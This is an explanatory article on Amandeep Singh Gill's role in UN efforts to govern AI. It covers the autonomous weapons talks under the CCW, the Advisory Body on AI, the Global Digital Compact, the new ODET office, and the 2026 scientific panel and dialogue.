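# Amandeep Singh Gill and the United Nations' push for global AI governance

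## The autonomous weapons talks and the lessons he drew from them, to 2022

Amandeep Singh Gill is an Indian diplomat who has been the United Nations Secretary-General's envoy on technology since 2022. He runs the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET), the part of the UN Secretariat that deals with artificial intelligence, and has worked on most of the UN's attempts to agree common rules for it. The earliest attempt was in 2017 and 2018, when he chaired the talks on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated. The talks led him to prefer shared principles to quick treaties, a preference he still holds.

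Gill trained as an electronics engineer and joined the Indian Foreign Service in 1992. He later headed the disarmament division of India's foreign ministry, completed a doctorate at King's College London on how states learn in nuclear forums, and represented India at the Conference on Disarmament, the standing arms control forum in Geneva. He also sat on India's AI Task Force, a panel that the commerce ministry set up in 2017 to advise on AI in the economy.

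### Who can decide what

The UN has no legislature. In the General Assembly each of the 193 member states has one vote, and a majority can pass a resolution, create a body or start treaty talks. Its resolutions are recommendations, except on the UN's own budget and internal affairs, and a treaty binds only the states that join it. The Secretary-General can propose, convene, appoint advisers and warn, but cannot make rules for governments. His envoys act on his authority and have none of their own, so in practice they draft, persuade and arrange meetings.

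The weapons talks took place outside the Assembly, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1981 treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols, including those on blinding lasers and incendiary weapons. Its parties, now 128, decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. A chair can set the order of business and propose wording but cannot override an objection.

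In 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN's independent expert on extrajudicial killings, warned about lethal robots in a report on human rights. Gill (2020), in *The changing role of multilateral forums in regulating armed conflict*, recalled that key delegations, including the main owners and users of armed drones, then pushed the matter over to the CCW. The CCW had the advantage that all the countries with strong AI programmes were parties and could add a new protocol if they agreed on one, but it also gave each of them a veto.

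### The expert group under Gill, 2017–2018

After three years of informal meetings, the parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts (the expert group), open to all of them, with Gill as its first chair. The group met for only 22 working days in three years: five in 2017, when unpaid contributions cut its schedule short, ten in 2018, and seven in 2019, after Gill had left the chair.

Gill prepared for the first session with a "food-for-thought paper" in September 2017, in which he asked the delegations questions instead of proposing a draft text. By his account in the United Nations' magazine (United Nations, 2018), the paper stimulated discussion during a week that also included nine working papers from governments and four expert panels on the legal, ethical, military and technical aspects. He wanted delegates to learn about the technology before they debated what to do with it.

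At the end of that week the states agreed that international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies fully to the potential development and use of lethal autonomous weapons. That law includes the duties to distinguish civilians from combatants and to keep force proportionate. The states could not take such agreement for granted, as a separate UN group on cyber security had broken down that same year, chiefly over whether international law applies to cyber conflict. The Chinese delegate in Geneva also raised concerns about the reference to humanitarian law. According to Gill, the delegate was told that the CCW talks were about armed conflict and lethal force, where that law was plainly relevant.

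Gill acknowledged that states had not settled whether they needed new law in addition to existing law. To handle the disagreement, he kept the agreed conclusions short and put the disputes, including the one over a pre-emptive ban, in a chair's summary. He issued the summary on his own responsibility, so no state had to approve it.

In April 2018 the group discussed how to define the weapons it was considering. An early definition could have missed designs not yet built or exempted weapons that some countries already owned, and Gill thought that the failed CCW negotiations on cluster munitions in 2011 must have been on some delegates' minds. So the group did what he calls a "LEGO exercise", stacking up the attributes that a definition would eventually need without choosing among them. The results appear in the United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts*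 (2018), where the states noted that technical features alone may not be enough to characterise these weapons, that autonomy is a spectrum, and that different functions of one weapon can have different degrees of it. Some delegations still held that a working definition was essential, but the group went on without one.

The same session dealt with human control. Many states and campaigners wanted to require "meaningful human control", while the United States preferred to speak of "appropriate" human judgement, and delegations read both phrases in different ways. Gill's contribution was a diagram, the "sunrise slide", that broke the dispute into smaller questions by laying out six points at which people deal with a weapon:

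| Stage | Where humans come in |
|---|---|
| 0 | Political direction, before development |
| 1 | Researching and developing the weapon |
| 2 | Testing it, judging the results and certifying it |
| 3 | Deploying it, training its users and keeping it under command |
| 4 | Using it, or calling off an attack |
| 5 | Assessment after use |

One example is a drone that circles an area and attacks the radars it finds. Ministers decide whether to build it, engineers choose its training data, testers certify it, a commander sets the area and hours of its operation, an operator may be able to call it off, and someone examines the wreckage afterwards. At each stage, delegates could ask how much human involvement the law requires and who should make the rule.

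The slide let the talks move forward, but it made one kind of evasion easier, since a government can point to careful testing and a well-trained commander and still field a weapon that nobody can stop after launch. The group's agreed wording on control after launch was weak. The states noted that human responsibility "could extend to intervention in the operation of a weapon", but only "to the extent possible or feasible".

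In August 2018 the group agreed on ten "possible guiding principles". Condensed from the United Nations report, they are:

1. International humanitarian law applies fully to all weapons systems, lethal autonomous weapons included.
2. Humans must keep responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, across the weapon's whole life cycle, because accountability cannot pass to machines.
3. States must ensure accountability for developing, deploying and using any emerging weapon, including through a responsible chain of human command and control.
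4. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use.
5. States developing or acquiring such weapons should consider physical security, safeguards against hacking and false data, and the risks of proliferation and of terrorists obtaining them.
6. Risk assessment and mitigation should be part of design, development, testing and deployment.
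7. States should consider how the technology could be used to uphold compliance with humanitarian law.
8. Policy measures should not treat the technology as if it were human.
9. Nothing done under the CCW should hamper progress in peaceful uses of autonomous technology, or access to them.
10. The CCW is an appropriate framework for the issue, and seeks a balance between military necessity and humanitarian considerations.

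Gill's 2020 article gives only nine of these. The seventh is missing, probably by a slip, since his 2018 account has it.

The states could not agree on what to build on the principles, so they recorded four options. The first was a legally binding instrument with prohibitions and regulations. Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed a mandate to negotiate one that would ensure human control over a weapon's critical functions. The second was a political declaration on human control and accountability. The third was practical work on existing law, such as sharing experience of the legal reviews states must carry out on new weapons. The fourth was to do nothing more, on the grounds that the law already covered the matter. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of advocacy groups, counted 26 states in favour of a ban in April 2018, with China supporting a ban on use only. It counted five that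 rejected negotiating any new law: France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Most parties held positions in between, and any one of the five could block a treaty.

### Did the principles lead anywhere?

Human Rights Watch, which then coordinated the Campaign, and the British group Article 36 attended the sessions and wanted treaty negotiations to start immediately. They and the Campaign complained that the talks were too slow to keep up with the technology. They also thought the principles were weak because these mostly restated states' existing obligations and omitted a duty to keep human control over attacks. The wording supports their point about control, a word that appears only once in the ten principles, in the phrase about a chain of command.

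Gill accepted part of this. He called the criticism that principles need a clear link to practice and accountability "valid". But he argued that on a complex and fast-moving issue, where consensus is hard to build, starting with principles lets agreements accumulate without committing anyone in advance to a particular kind of final agreement. General principles could lead to binding measures later.

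Events at first supported this prediction. In 2019 the group added an eleventh principle, which came close to what the campaigners had wanted. Under it, interaction between humans and machines, at whatever stages of a weapon's life it takes place, should ensure that the weapon's use complies with international law. In judging how much interaction is needed, states should consider the operational context and the capabilities of the weapon as a whole. Gill then proposed that states treat the eleven principles as core norms and add practical understandings on national weapons reviews. Further understandings would address the quality of human-machine interaction and could also cover software that only advises commanders. States would also discuss new technology regularly with industry. He suggested that the CCW's Review Conference of 2021 could adopt the whole scheme.

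The parties could not agree in December 2021 on a mandate to negotiate, and settled for more talks. Two years later they asked the expert group to formulate elements of an instrument by 2026, without deciding whether it would be binding. In December 2023 the General Assembly, where no state has a veto, passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4, with Russia and India among those against. The resolution did not oblige any state to negotiate.

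The deadline fell at the Review Conference of November 2026. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations, and nearly 100 countries had spoken in favour of negotiating a binding ban, according to a news report reposted in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the fullest account of the bargaining, but it appeared in a newsletter published by the advocacy group Lex International, so it is not a neutral source. Russia began the week by blocking the agenda. By Thursday evening, all the operative parts of the proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 were in square brackets, which mark disputed text. On Friday night the majority gave up the word "protocol" for "an instrument". At about two in the morning the text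 still said that states would "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both expressions, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed.

The parties will try to draw up an instrument by 2028, but whether it will be binding remains open. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement", though she allowed that the glass might be half empty (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, welcomed it as a step forward. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

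This record weakens Gill's prediction but does not refute it. Some agreement did accumulate. A treaty was one of four options in 2018, and the parties now have a mandate to draft an instrument of some kind. But that mandate came seven years after the eleventh principle, and the agreement that grew in the meantime was among states that already wanted rules. Russia and the United States, whose consent the CCW requires, hardly changed their positions. It would be unfair to blame the principles for this, because a demand for a treaty in 2018 would have met the same veto.

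The tenth principle is harder to defend. By endorsing the CCW as an appropriate framework, states lent authority to the one forum where a single government could block them. Governments that wanted to ban landmines and cluster munitions had gone outside the CCW to conclude treaties in 1997 and 2008, without the largest military powers. The phrase "an appropriate framework" leaves room for others, and Løvold argues that states serious about autonomous weapons must now do the same. The drawback is that such a treaty would not include the countries most likely to build these weapons.

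### Why nuclear arms control fits AI badly

Gill had spent much of his career on nuclear questions, and after leaving the chair he explained why that experience was a poor guide to AI. In his 2019 essay *Artificial Intelligence and International Security: The Long View*, he observed that disarmament specialists are used to tanks, aircraft and missiles, to a leisurely pace, and to binding law with intrusive inspections. Lethal autonomy, he argued, is less a matter of "discrete, countable systems" than of AI spreading into weapons of every kind. The technology seemed to shift about every six months. Checking training data and algorithms against an agreed rule is a different task from inspecting a plant that makes nuclear or chemical material. Private companies hold the patents and employ the best engineers, but they have no seat in disarmament forums.

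The 2020 article took the comparison further. A bomb programme has to either enrich uranium or separate plutonium from spent fuel, and inspectors can monitor both processes. Software has no equivalent step to monitor. Anyone can copy it, repurpose it and combine it with hardware, and whether it is a weapon depends on how someone uses it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty could name five nuclear powers because few states could build nuclear weapons, whereas digital weapons have no fixed group of owners. Parity, the idea behind the American and Soviet treaties, requires capabilities that both sides can estimate and count. Gill added that he could not recall a single exchange with industry in the UN disarmament bodies where he worked between 2010 and 2017.

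He instead proposed rules in three tiers. Companies and engineers would set standards for robust software and for assessing risks. National governments would review weapons, keep designs traceable and pass laws. International bodies would clarify how existing law applies and, where necessary, negotiate new norms. He compared the tiers to sliding doors, since the boundaries between them could move as the technology changed. Governments that voluntarily shared their experience in Geneva would press one another to be more diligent. Much of this is soft law, meaning non-binding principles and standards that guide conduct. But Gill wrote in the 2019 essay that binding norms would "eventually" be necessary, and in the 2020 article he reserved intrusive verification for cases where the stakes are very high.

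Gill's diagnosis is better than his remedy of peer pressure. Peer pressure works on governments that disclose what they have, but Gill noted in 2019 that no state admitted to owning a lethal autonomous weapon. His contrast with nuclear treaties is also weaker than it seems, because arms control does not always depend on counting weapons. The CCW's protocol on blinding lasers, for example, bans a type of weapon without any inspections. The difficulty of verifying an algorithm is a stronger reason to doubt that a treaty would catch violators than to reject written limits on what soldiers may do.

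In a footnote to the 2020 article, Gill granted that research funding, datasets or computing capacity could in theory serve as choke points for autonomous weapons, but he found practical ways of preventing their military use "impossible to envision". Yet in October 2022 the United States used computing capacity as a choke point by restricting exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines for making them, citing military use as a reason. It could do this because a handful of companies in a few countries design and manufacture the chips and build the equipment. Washington has tightened and loosened the rules several times since, and smugglers have found ways round them.

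Gill's claim was closer to the truth for the weapons he was discussing. The controls affect the huge clusters of chips that train the largest models, while a drone can recognise a vehicle with a small, cheap processor. They also do not separate military from civilian use, since they deny chips to hospitals and armies alike. They are the policy of one country and its allies against a rival, and offer no model for a rule that all the parties to the CCW might accept. But the footnote was wrong as a general claim about AI, and it ruled out a line of thought that arms control specialists have since taken up.

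### Digital cooperation and health, 2018–2022

Outside the weapons talks, Gill was executive director and co-lead of the secretariat for the High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation from 2018 to 2019. Secretary-General António Guterres had convened the panel under Melinda Gates and Jack Ma. Its report led Guterres to propose an advisory body on AI and a technology envoy in 2020, so Gill had helped prepare the envoy post he would later hold. He then directed I-DAIR, the International Digital Health and AI Research Collaborative in Geneva, which sought to let researchers in richer and poorer countries work together on health data. The practical problem there was who had the data, skills and computing power to use AI at all, and he brought that question to his UN post in 2022.

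## The advisory body on AI and the Global Digital Compact, 2022–2024

António Guterres appointed Gill as his Envoy on Technology on 10 June 2022. Gill was chosen over European candidates who had been the favourites, according to *UN Appoints Envoy on Technology*, a briefing by the consultancy Access Partnership. The first envoy had taken office only in 2021, and an acting envoy was filling in when Gill arrived.

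The envoy advises the UN's senior leadership on trends in technology. He also promotes digital cooperation and serves as a "first port of call" for governments, companies and civil society groups, according to the UN's *About the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies*. He has no authority to give orders, even inside the UN. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which sets technical standards, and UNESCO, which adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, answer to their own member states. In 2021, the envoy's office and a UN department surveyed digital work across the UN system, and more than 40 UN entities submitted over 500 entries.

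The General Assembly's budget advisers reported in the United Nations' *Revised estimates resulting from General Assembly resolution 79/1* (2024) that Gill's office had received $5.27 million in voluntary contributions in almost four years. Over 60 per cent came from the European Union and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, an American charity. In November 2024 the office had 11 positions, two of them vacant and three held by junior officers.

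### The Advisory Body

Guterres convened the Advisory Body on AI in October 2023, after ChatGPT had made the subject urgent for governments. He chose 39 people from 33 countries out of more than 2,000 nominations, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. Governments nominated some candidates, and others answered a public call. The co-chairs were Carme Artigas, then Spain's state secretary for AI, and James Manyika, a senior executive at Google. Members included executives from OpenAI and Microsoft, a minister from the United Arab Emirates, Chinese and Russian academics, and Jaan Tallinn, a funder of research on extinction risk. All served in a personal capacity. The company executives knew the technology firsthand, but their employers had an interest in light regulation.

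Gill was a member too, and his office housed the Body's secretariat. The terms of reference provided for 38 members and a "member Secretary", which was presumably his seat. His staff also ran the Body's survey of AI risks, which 348 experts from 68 countries answered. They invited people from their own contacts and the members', so the answers reflect the views of people already close to the process.

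This double role gave Gill an interest in the outcome, because the Body later recommended an AI office in the Secretariat that would do work similar to what his office was already doing. This does not show that he steered the result. He was one of 39 members, and they described their final text as a "majority consensus" that no one had to endorse in full. The Body's conclusions therefore cannot be taken as Gill's own views.

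The members issued an interim report in December 2023. They held that AI governance should include everyone, serve the public interest, develop in step with the governance of data, and work through a universal network of governments and other groups. It should also rest on the UN Charter, human rights law and the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's development targets for 2030. The United Nations' *UN AI Advisory Body calls for grounding artificial intelligence in universal principles* (2023) presented seven governance functions as the centre of the report. In short form, they were:

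1. Assess where AI is heading and build scientific consensus about it.
2. Make the various national and regional rules compatible, and ground them in international norms.
3. Harmonise standards and frameworks for safety and risk management.
4. Help countries to develop and use AI for economic and social benefit.
5. Pool talent, computing power and data for the development goals.
6. Monitor risks, report incidents and coordinate emergency responses.
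7. Secure compliance and accountability, if necessary through binding norms.

The list ran roughly from the easiest function to set up to the hardest. The members left open which institutions should carry them out.

They then consulted for months, holding 18 "deep dives" with more than 500 experts and taking in over 250 written submissions, while Gill's office visited China, Brussels and Paris. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI published *Governing AI for Humanity* on 19 September 2024. Its best-known finding came from a review of seven AI initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD's principles and the Bletchley Declaration of 2023. Seven rich countries were party to all of them and 118 countries to none, including 48 of the 54 African states. The count slightly overstates the exclusion, since groups such as the G7 and G20 exclude most countries by design, and the members left out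 both regional initiatives and UNESCO's recommendation, which nearly every country had adopted. Still, most African governments were absent from the main interregional talks on AI outside the UN.

The final report replaced the seven functions with seven recommendations for new mechanisms. The first five functions have recognisable successors among the recommendations. The sixth survived only as a proposal that states voluntarily share information about serious incidents, and the seventh moved to a closing discussion of what an agency might one day do.

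Global Partners Digital, a British digital rights group that had worked closely with the members, objected to this change. In its paper *The Final Report of HLAB-AI* (2024), the group called the result more like a "plug-in" than the ambitious intervention the interim report had promised. It thought the members had stopped asking which functions the world needed and settled for filling gaps between existing schemes. It wanted the UN to build up its capacity to monitor risks and harmonise standards before widening access. It also feared the new mechanisms would be irrelevant in a field already full of AI initiatives.

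The members answered that they had considered what states could realistically achieve within a year. On the danger of irrelevance, Gill could point to a closer partnership on AI that he and the OECD's deputy head announced three days after the report came out. The group was right that the Body had retreated. But a bolder programme probably would not have got further, since the governments that adopted the Global Digital Compact that same week accepted only part of the reduced one.

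### Which institution to copy

In May 2023 the leaders of OpenAI suggested an international authority for the most powerful AI systems, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and in June Guterres said he would favour a similar body. Others wanted an AI version of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) or of CERN, the European physics laboratory. The Advisory Body's terms of reference allowed it to recommend the functions, form and timetable of a new agency.

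The IPCC's scientists assess published work on climate change, rather than doing new research, and report to governments, which then negotiate from a shared account of the evidence. The Body considered the IPCC a useful model and drew on it more than on any other model in proposing a scientific panel on AI. An IPCC assessment takes years, so the Body asked for a report every year, thematic digests every quarter and special reports on new risks. Climate scientists also publish most of what they know, whereas much of the knowledge about advanced AI is inside a few companies. The Body hoped that companies would share information with the panel but proposed no way to make them do so.

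The IAEA rests on a bargain in which states accept safeguards to show that they are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, and in return get help with peaceful uses of nuclear energy. The agency has comprehensive safeguards agreements with 182 states, and the possibility of Security Council action backs up its inspectors. The Body argued that the comparison with AI fails because nuclear energy depends on specific materials and well-defined processes, largely under state control. AI is a loose term for software with countless uses, much of it in private hands, and turning it into a weapon may not be expensive or hard to hide. Gill had made much the same argument about AI in weapons in 2020.

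The argument is stronger for small systems than for the largest ones. Companies train the largest systems in expensive, conspicuous data centres, and the Body described computing power as one of the biggest barriers to entry. An inspector could find such a site but would have a harder time working out what its owners were training there.

In any case, the Body's main reason for not recommending an inspection agency was political. Its members reported that nobody had yet made the case for a body with powers of "reporting, monitoring, verification and enforcement", and that governments showed little appetite for an expensive new organisation. They listed developments that might change the calculation:

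- the prospect of AI systems that nobody can control or contain;
- systems in use that nobody can trace to a person, company or state;
- signs of "superintelligence", which they did not see in the systems of 2024.

The members also warned that AI moves so fast that waiting for a threat to emerge could mean responding too late. They proposed that the scientific panel and the policy dialogue keep watch. This is the weakest part of the report, because the members made no one responsible for declaring that the world had reached one of these thresholds, and states would still have to negotiate an agency from scratch afterwards.

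CERN pools money, scientists and equipment from many countries for experiments that none of them could easily afford alone. The Body liked this pooling but did not want a single site. Particle physicists can gather around one machine, but AI research has to serve hospitals, farms and speakers of local languages in many places, and it has a commercial value that fundamental physics lacks. The members therefore proposed a "distributed-CERN", a network of centres, ideally one or two in each region, whose users would share computing time.

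They found two more models outside the usual debate. Airlines need access to foreign airports, which gives them and their governments a reason to meet the safety standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989 to fight money laundering, has no treaty, but its members review one another's laws, and a bad review damages a country's reputation. This resembles the peer pressure that Gill had recommended for autonomous weapons. It works in finance partly because banks and investors react to bad reviews, and nobody can put similar pressure on an army or an AI company.

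### Negotiating the Compact

Governments wrote the Compact themselves. Guterres had proposed it in 2021, and he set out his ideas for it in a policy brief in May 2023. Gill's office helped map the existing UN forums for the brief. Sweden and Zambia then led the negotiations as co-facilitators, consulting delegations and issuing successive drafts until no state was prepared to block the text.

One dispute was over the UN's place beside the bodies that already ran or discussed the internet. Engineers, companies and non-profit organisations manage much of the internet's technical side, and since 2006 the UN has convened an annual Internet Governance Forum, which is open to anyone and involves no negotiations. The policy brief proposed a Digital Cooperation Forum, which many in the technical community saw as a rival. In July 2024 Vint Cerf, Tim Berners-Lee and other internet pioneers warned Guterres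 and Gill in an open letter that the draft Compact could lead to more centralised control by governments.

The critics got their way in the final text of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact*. It contains no Digital Cooperation Forum, and in it governments recognised the existing Internet Governance Forum (IGF) as "the primary multi-stakeholder platform" for internet governance. But they also asked for a new office in the Secretariat, so the argument continued. Global Partners Digital pointed out that the scattered system, despite its faults, gave outside groups many places to be heard, and that a single office, probably in New York, might be more closed. *Digital Governance Needs the IGF*, an essay on the policy site Tech Policy Press, gave the forum priority over the new office. The Secretariat told the budget advisers that the office would do "horizontal facilitation and not hierarchical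 oversight". That addresses the fear of control, but not the complaint that outsiders might find one office harder to influence than many.

In a familiar dispute over human rights, Western governments and rights groups wanted firm protection for individuals online, while China, Russia and some developing countries put more weight on sovereignty and the right to development. The Compact accommodates both positions. Governments promised to uphold human rights law throughout the life of a technology and to refrain from internet shutdowns, and they named the right to development alongside civil and political rights. They also agreed to carry out the Compact while "respecting national policies and priorities", a phrase that a government could cite to defend a censorship law. The policy brief had proposed an advisory mechanism on digital rights under the UN human rights office. In the final text,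 governments only acknowledged the office's efforts to give such advice, on request and with voluntary funds.

States also clashed over cross-border data flows and the military use of technology, according to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German political foundation. They settled the military question by limiting the Compact to the "non-military domain", which left autonomous weapons to the CCW. The dispute over data shows in the wording of the fourth objective. In the May 2024 draft of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024), states were to advance "responsible and equitable international data governance". By the United Nations draft of 26 June, "international" had become "interoperable", which lets each country keep its own rules as long as they can work with other countries' rules.

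Two General Assembly resolutions adopted during the negotiations show where agreement was possible. In March 2024 the United States led one on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development, and in July China led one on capacity-building, meaning help for countries that lack the skills, data and computing power to use AI. Each country supported the other's resolution, which was an achievement given their open competition over AI, and both passed without a vote. But both resolutions excluded military uses, and neither required governments or companies to stop any activity.

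World leaders adopted the Compact on 22 September 2024 as an annex to a broader agreement, the Pact for the Future. Russia proposed a last-minute amendment against interference in states' domestic affairs. The Assembly voted 143 to 7, with 15 abstentions, not to consider it, and then adopted the whole package without a vote.

### What governments took from the Advisory Body

The Body published its final report only three days before governments adopted the Compact, so the Compact was not a response to it. But the negotiators had the interim report and knew of the proposal for a global fund, which the Compact mentions by name. Comparing the Compact with the Body's programme shows how much of it governments were ready to accept.

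| The Body's recommendation | What governments agreed in the Compact | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. An international scientific panel, with annual, quarterly and special reports | A scientific panel with balanced geographic representation; details left to later talks | Adopted |
| 2. A policy dialogue twice a year, where states could also share information about serious AI incidents | A Global Dialogue on the margins of existing UN meetings; no set frequency and no mention of incidents | Adopted in outline |
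| 3. An AI standards exchange, with a register of definitions and standards | A call for standards organisations to work together | Weakened; no exchange |
| 4. A network of UN-affiliated centres offering training, computing power and data | Encouragement for partnerships and use of existing mechanisms | Weakened; no network |
| 5. A global fund for AI | A request that the Secretary-General propose voluntary financing options | Postponed |
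| 6. A global framework for AI training data | A working group on data governance in general | Replaced by talks |
| 7. An AI office in the Secretariat | A request for a plan for an office built on the envoy's, covering digital technology as a whole | Adopted in a broader form |

The Global Digital Compact kept less of the Advisory Body's data proposal than of its other proposals. The Advisory Body wanted common standards for recording where training data comes from and how developers use it. It also proposed model contracts for sharing data across borders, and data trusts, in which trustees manage access on behalf of the people who supply the data. It suggested that a legal body such as the UN Commission on International Trade Law could start the process, and stressed that its proposed framework would create no new data rights.

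Governments instead asked the Commission on Science and Technology for Development, a UN forum that advises on policy, to set up a working group to discuss data governance "at all levels as relevant for development" and report to the Assembly by its 2026–2027 session. The group could recommend principles, but its mandate in the Compact did not specifically include AI training data. The Secretariat requested one temporary officer for two years to support the group, and the budget advisers recommended one year.

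Governments thus agreed most readily to mechanisms for study and discussion, which cost little and bind nobody. They were more reluctant when the Body asked for money or for shared rules on something of commercial value. The panel and the dialogue were still a gain for Gill's side, since all UN members could now take part in discussions that had mostly taken place in smaller groups.

### From envoy to office

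Most of the money Guterres requested for carrying out the Compact in 2025 was for the new office, ODET. He proposed 16 posts for it, of which ten would be new and six would come from the envoy's office, with their funding moving from donations to the UN's regular budget. The Assembly's budget advisers supported moving the six posts but rejected the new ones. In their report, they asked for a fuller map of the UN's existing coordination bodies, to avoid duplication, and said the office should grow in phases.

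The Assembly decided on 24 December 2024, and its budget committee followed that advice, according to *UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies established*, an account by the civil society project CADE. The International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD) reported that governments approved $2.9 million for the Pact for the Future as a whole for 2025, instead of the $8.5 million Guterres had requested.

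ODET opened on 1 January 2025 with Gill at its head. It kept the envoy's three tasks of advising, advocating and convening, and took on two more: strengthening coordination across the UN system and supporting the follow-up to the Compact. It still had no authority over the agencies it was supposed to coordinate. But Gill's core staff no longer depended on donor funding, and his office now had the backing of a decision by the member states as well as the support of one Secretary-General.

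## The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue, 2025–2026

In the Compact, governments had promised a scientific panel and a dialogue on AI but left the details for later. Costa Rica and Spain led the talks that followed, and on 26 August 2025 the General Assembly adopted the resulting four-page text, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), without a vote. Its wording explains much of what the two bodies have and have not done since.

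### What the two bodies may do

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Scientific Panel) has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. Every year they must produce one summary report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, and they can add briefs on particular themes. They work from existing research. The resolution gives them no right to inspect companies or demand data from them.

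The Secretary-General had to publish an open call and recommend 40 people for the Assembly to appoint. Governments could nominate people, but he only had to give their nominations "due consideration". Candidates had to declare conflicts of interest. No more than two members could share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN staff could not serve.

The reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The experts can write that AI companies design most of the safety tests for their own models, and can describe what outside testing would add, but they are not supposed to tell governments to require it. This leaves the decision with governments and gives the scientists some protection, since a government that dislikes a finding has less reason to fight a report that makes no policy recommendations.

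Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries before joining the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the Panel's independence was contentious in the negotiations. His side wanted governments to guide the Panel's administration and have more say in nominations, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. The delegates could not agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague text that left the Panel to work out its own procedures. Unlike the IPCC's summaries for policymakers, which governments approve, the Panel's summaries need no one's approval. This gives the experts more freedom but also makes it easier for governments to disown their findings.

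The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting of governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups. It lasts up to two days, takes place alongside an existing UN meeting and alternates between Geneva and New York. Its agenda includes safe and trustworthy AI, capacity-building, human rights, human oversight, open-source models and ways to make national rules compatible. The President of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs, who choose the main topics and write a summary. Gill had used such a summary in the weapons talks. Only the co-chairs of the second Dialogue, in 2027, have to seek agreement among governments on "common understandings" about priorities.

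Governments limited both bodies to the non-military domain, as they had in the Compact. The Panel is the UN's only standing scientific body on AI, but it cannot assess military uses of the systems it studies, so its members set aside the military aspects of chemical and biological risks.

### What Gill and his office do

The Assembly gave neither body new money. It asked the Secretary-General to support them from existing resources, drawing on the whole UN system, and invited donations. Oweke reports that governments were unwilling to hand the Panel's secretariat to ODET and preferred to rely on a working group of UN agencies. The governments also wanted the UN to handle only administration and logistics.

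Gill still ended up coordinating the secretariat, and eight of his staff handle its coordination, fundraising and communications. Nine rapporteurs come from other parts of the UN, and three editors from the United Nations University answer to the Panel on matters of substance. According to the UN's *FAQ* on the Panel, the secretariat does not direct the scientific work and the UN does not review or approve the findings.

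ODET also helped choose the experts by reviewing candidates with the ITU and UNESCO, according to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. The safeguards therefore protect the Panel's writing better than the selection of its members. ODET has less influence over the Dialogue, where it supports the two ambassadors in charge and shares the work with other UN bodies.

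### Forty experts and a recorded vote

The open call ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025 and drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries. Guterres recommended 19 women and 21 men from 37 countries. Only China, Germany and the United States have two members each.

| UN regional group | Members | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and others | 15 | Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada, Finland, France, Germany (2), Israel, Italy, Spain, Türkiye, United Kingdom, United States (2) |
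| Asia and the Pacific | 10 | China (2), India, Iran, Japan, Pakistan, Philippines, Singapore, South Korea, United Arab Emirates |
| Africa | 8 | Burkina Faso, Cabo Verde, Egypt, Ethiopia, Nigeria, Senegal, South Africa, Uganda |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 4 | Brazil, Chile, Mexico, Saint Kitts and Nevis |
| Eastern Europe | 3 | Latvia, Poland, Russia |

The Western group has about 30 of the UN's 193 members and more than a third of the Panel's seats, while Africa's 54 states have a fifth. The seats are still spread much more widely than the AI industry is. But nationality is an imperfect guide to a Panel member's ties. Oweke counts four Panel members whose main jobs are at big American technology firms, and none of them is American. Both Americans on the Panel come from universities.

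On 12 February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on the list of 40 nominees to the Panel. The Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2, with Paraguay joining the United States against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the UN's account of the meeting. The American delegate called the Panel and the Dialogue "a significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. The UN recorded no explanation from Paraguay. Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to its Russian member, Andrei Neznamov, who it said had close links to Russian state institutions, including a management post at a state-owned bank. The Assembly voted on the list as a whole, so Ukraine could not vote against him alone.

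The margin was wide, but 72 states cast no vote. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did China and Russia. The British delegate urged the members to agree on and publish rules for how they would use evidence and handle disagreements.

### What the Panel found

At their first meeting, on 3 March, the members elected two co-chairs: Yoshua Bengio of Canada, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, and Maria Ressa of the Philippines, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate. The members then had about three months to write a preliminary report, during which they met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. The panel released the report on 1 July (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026).

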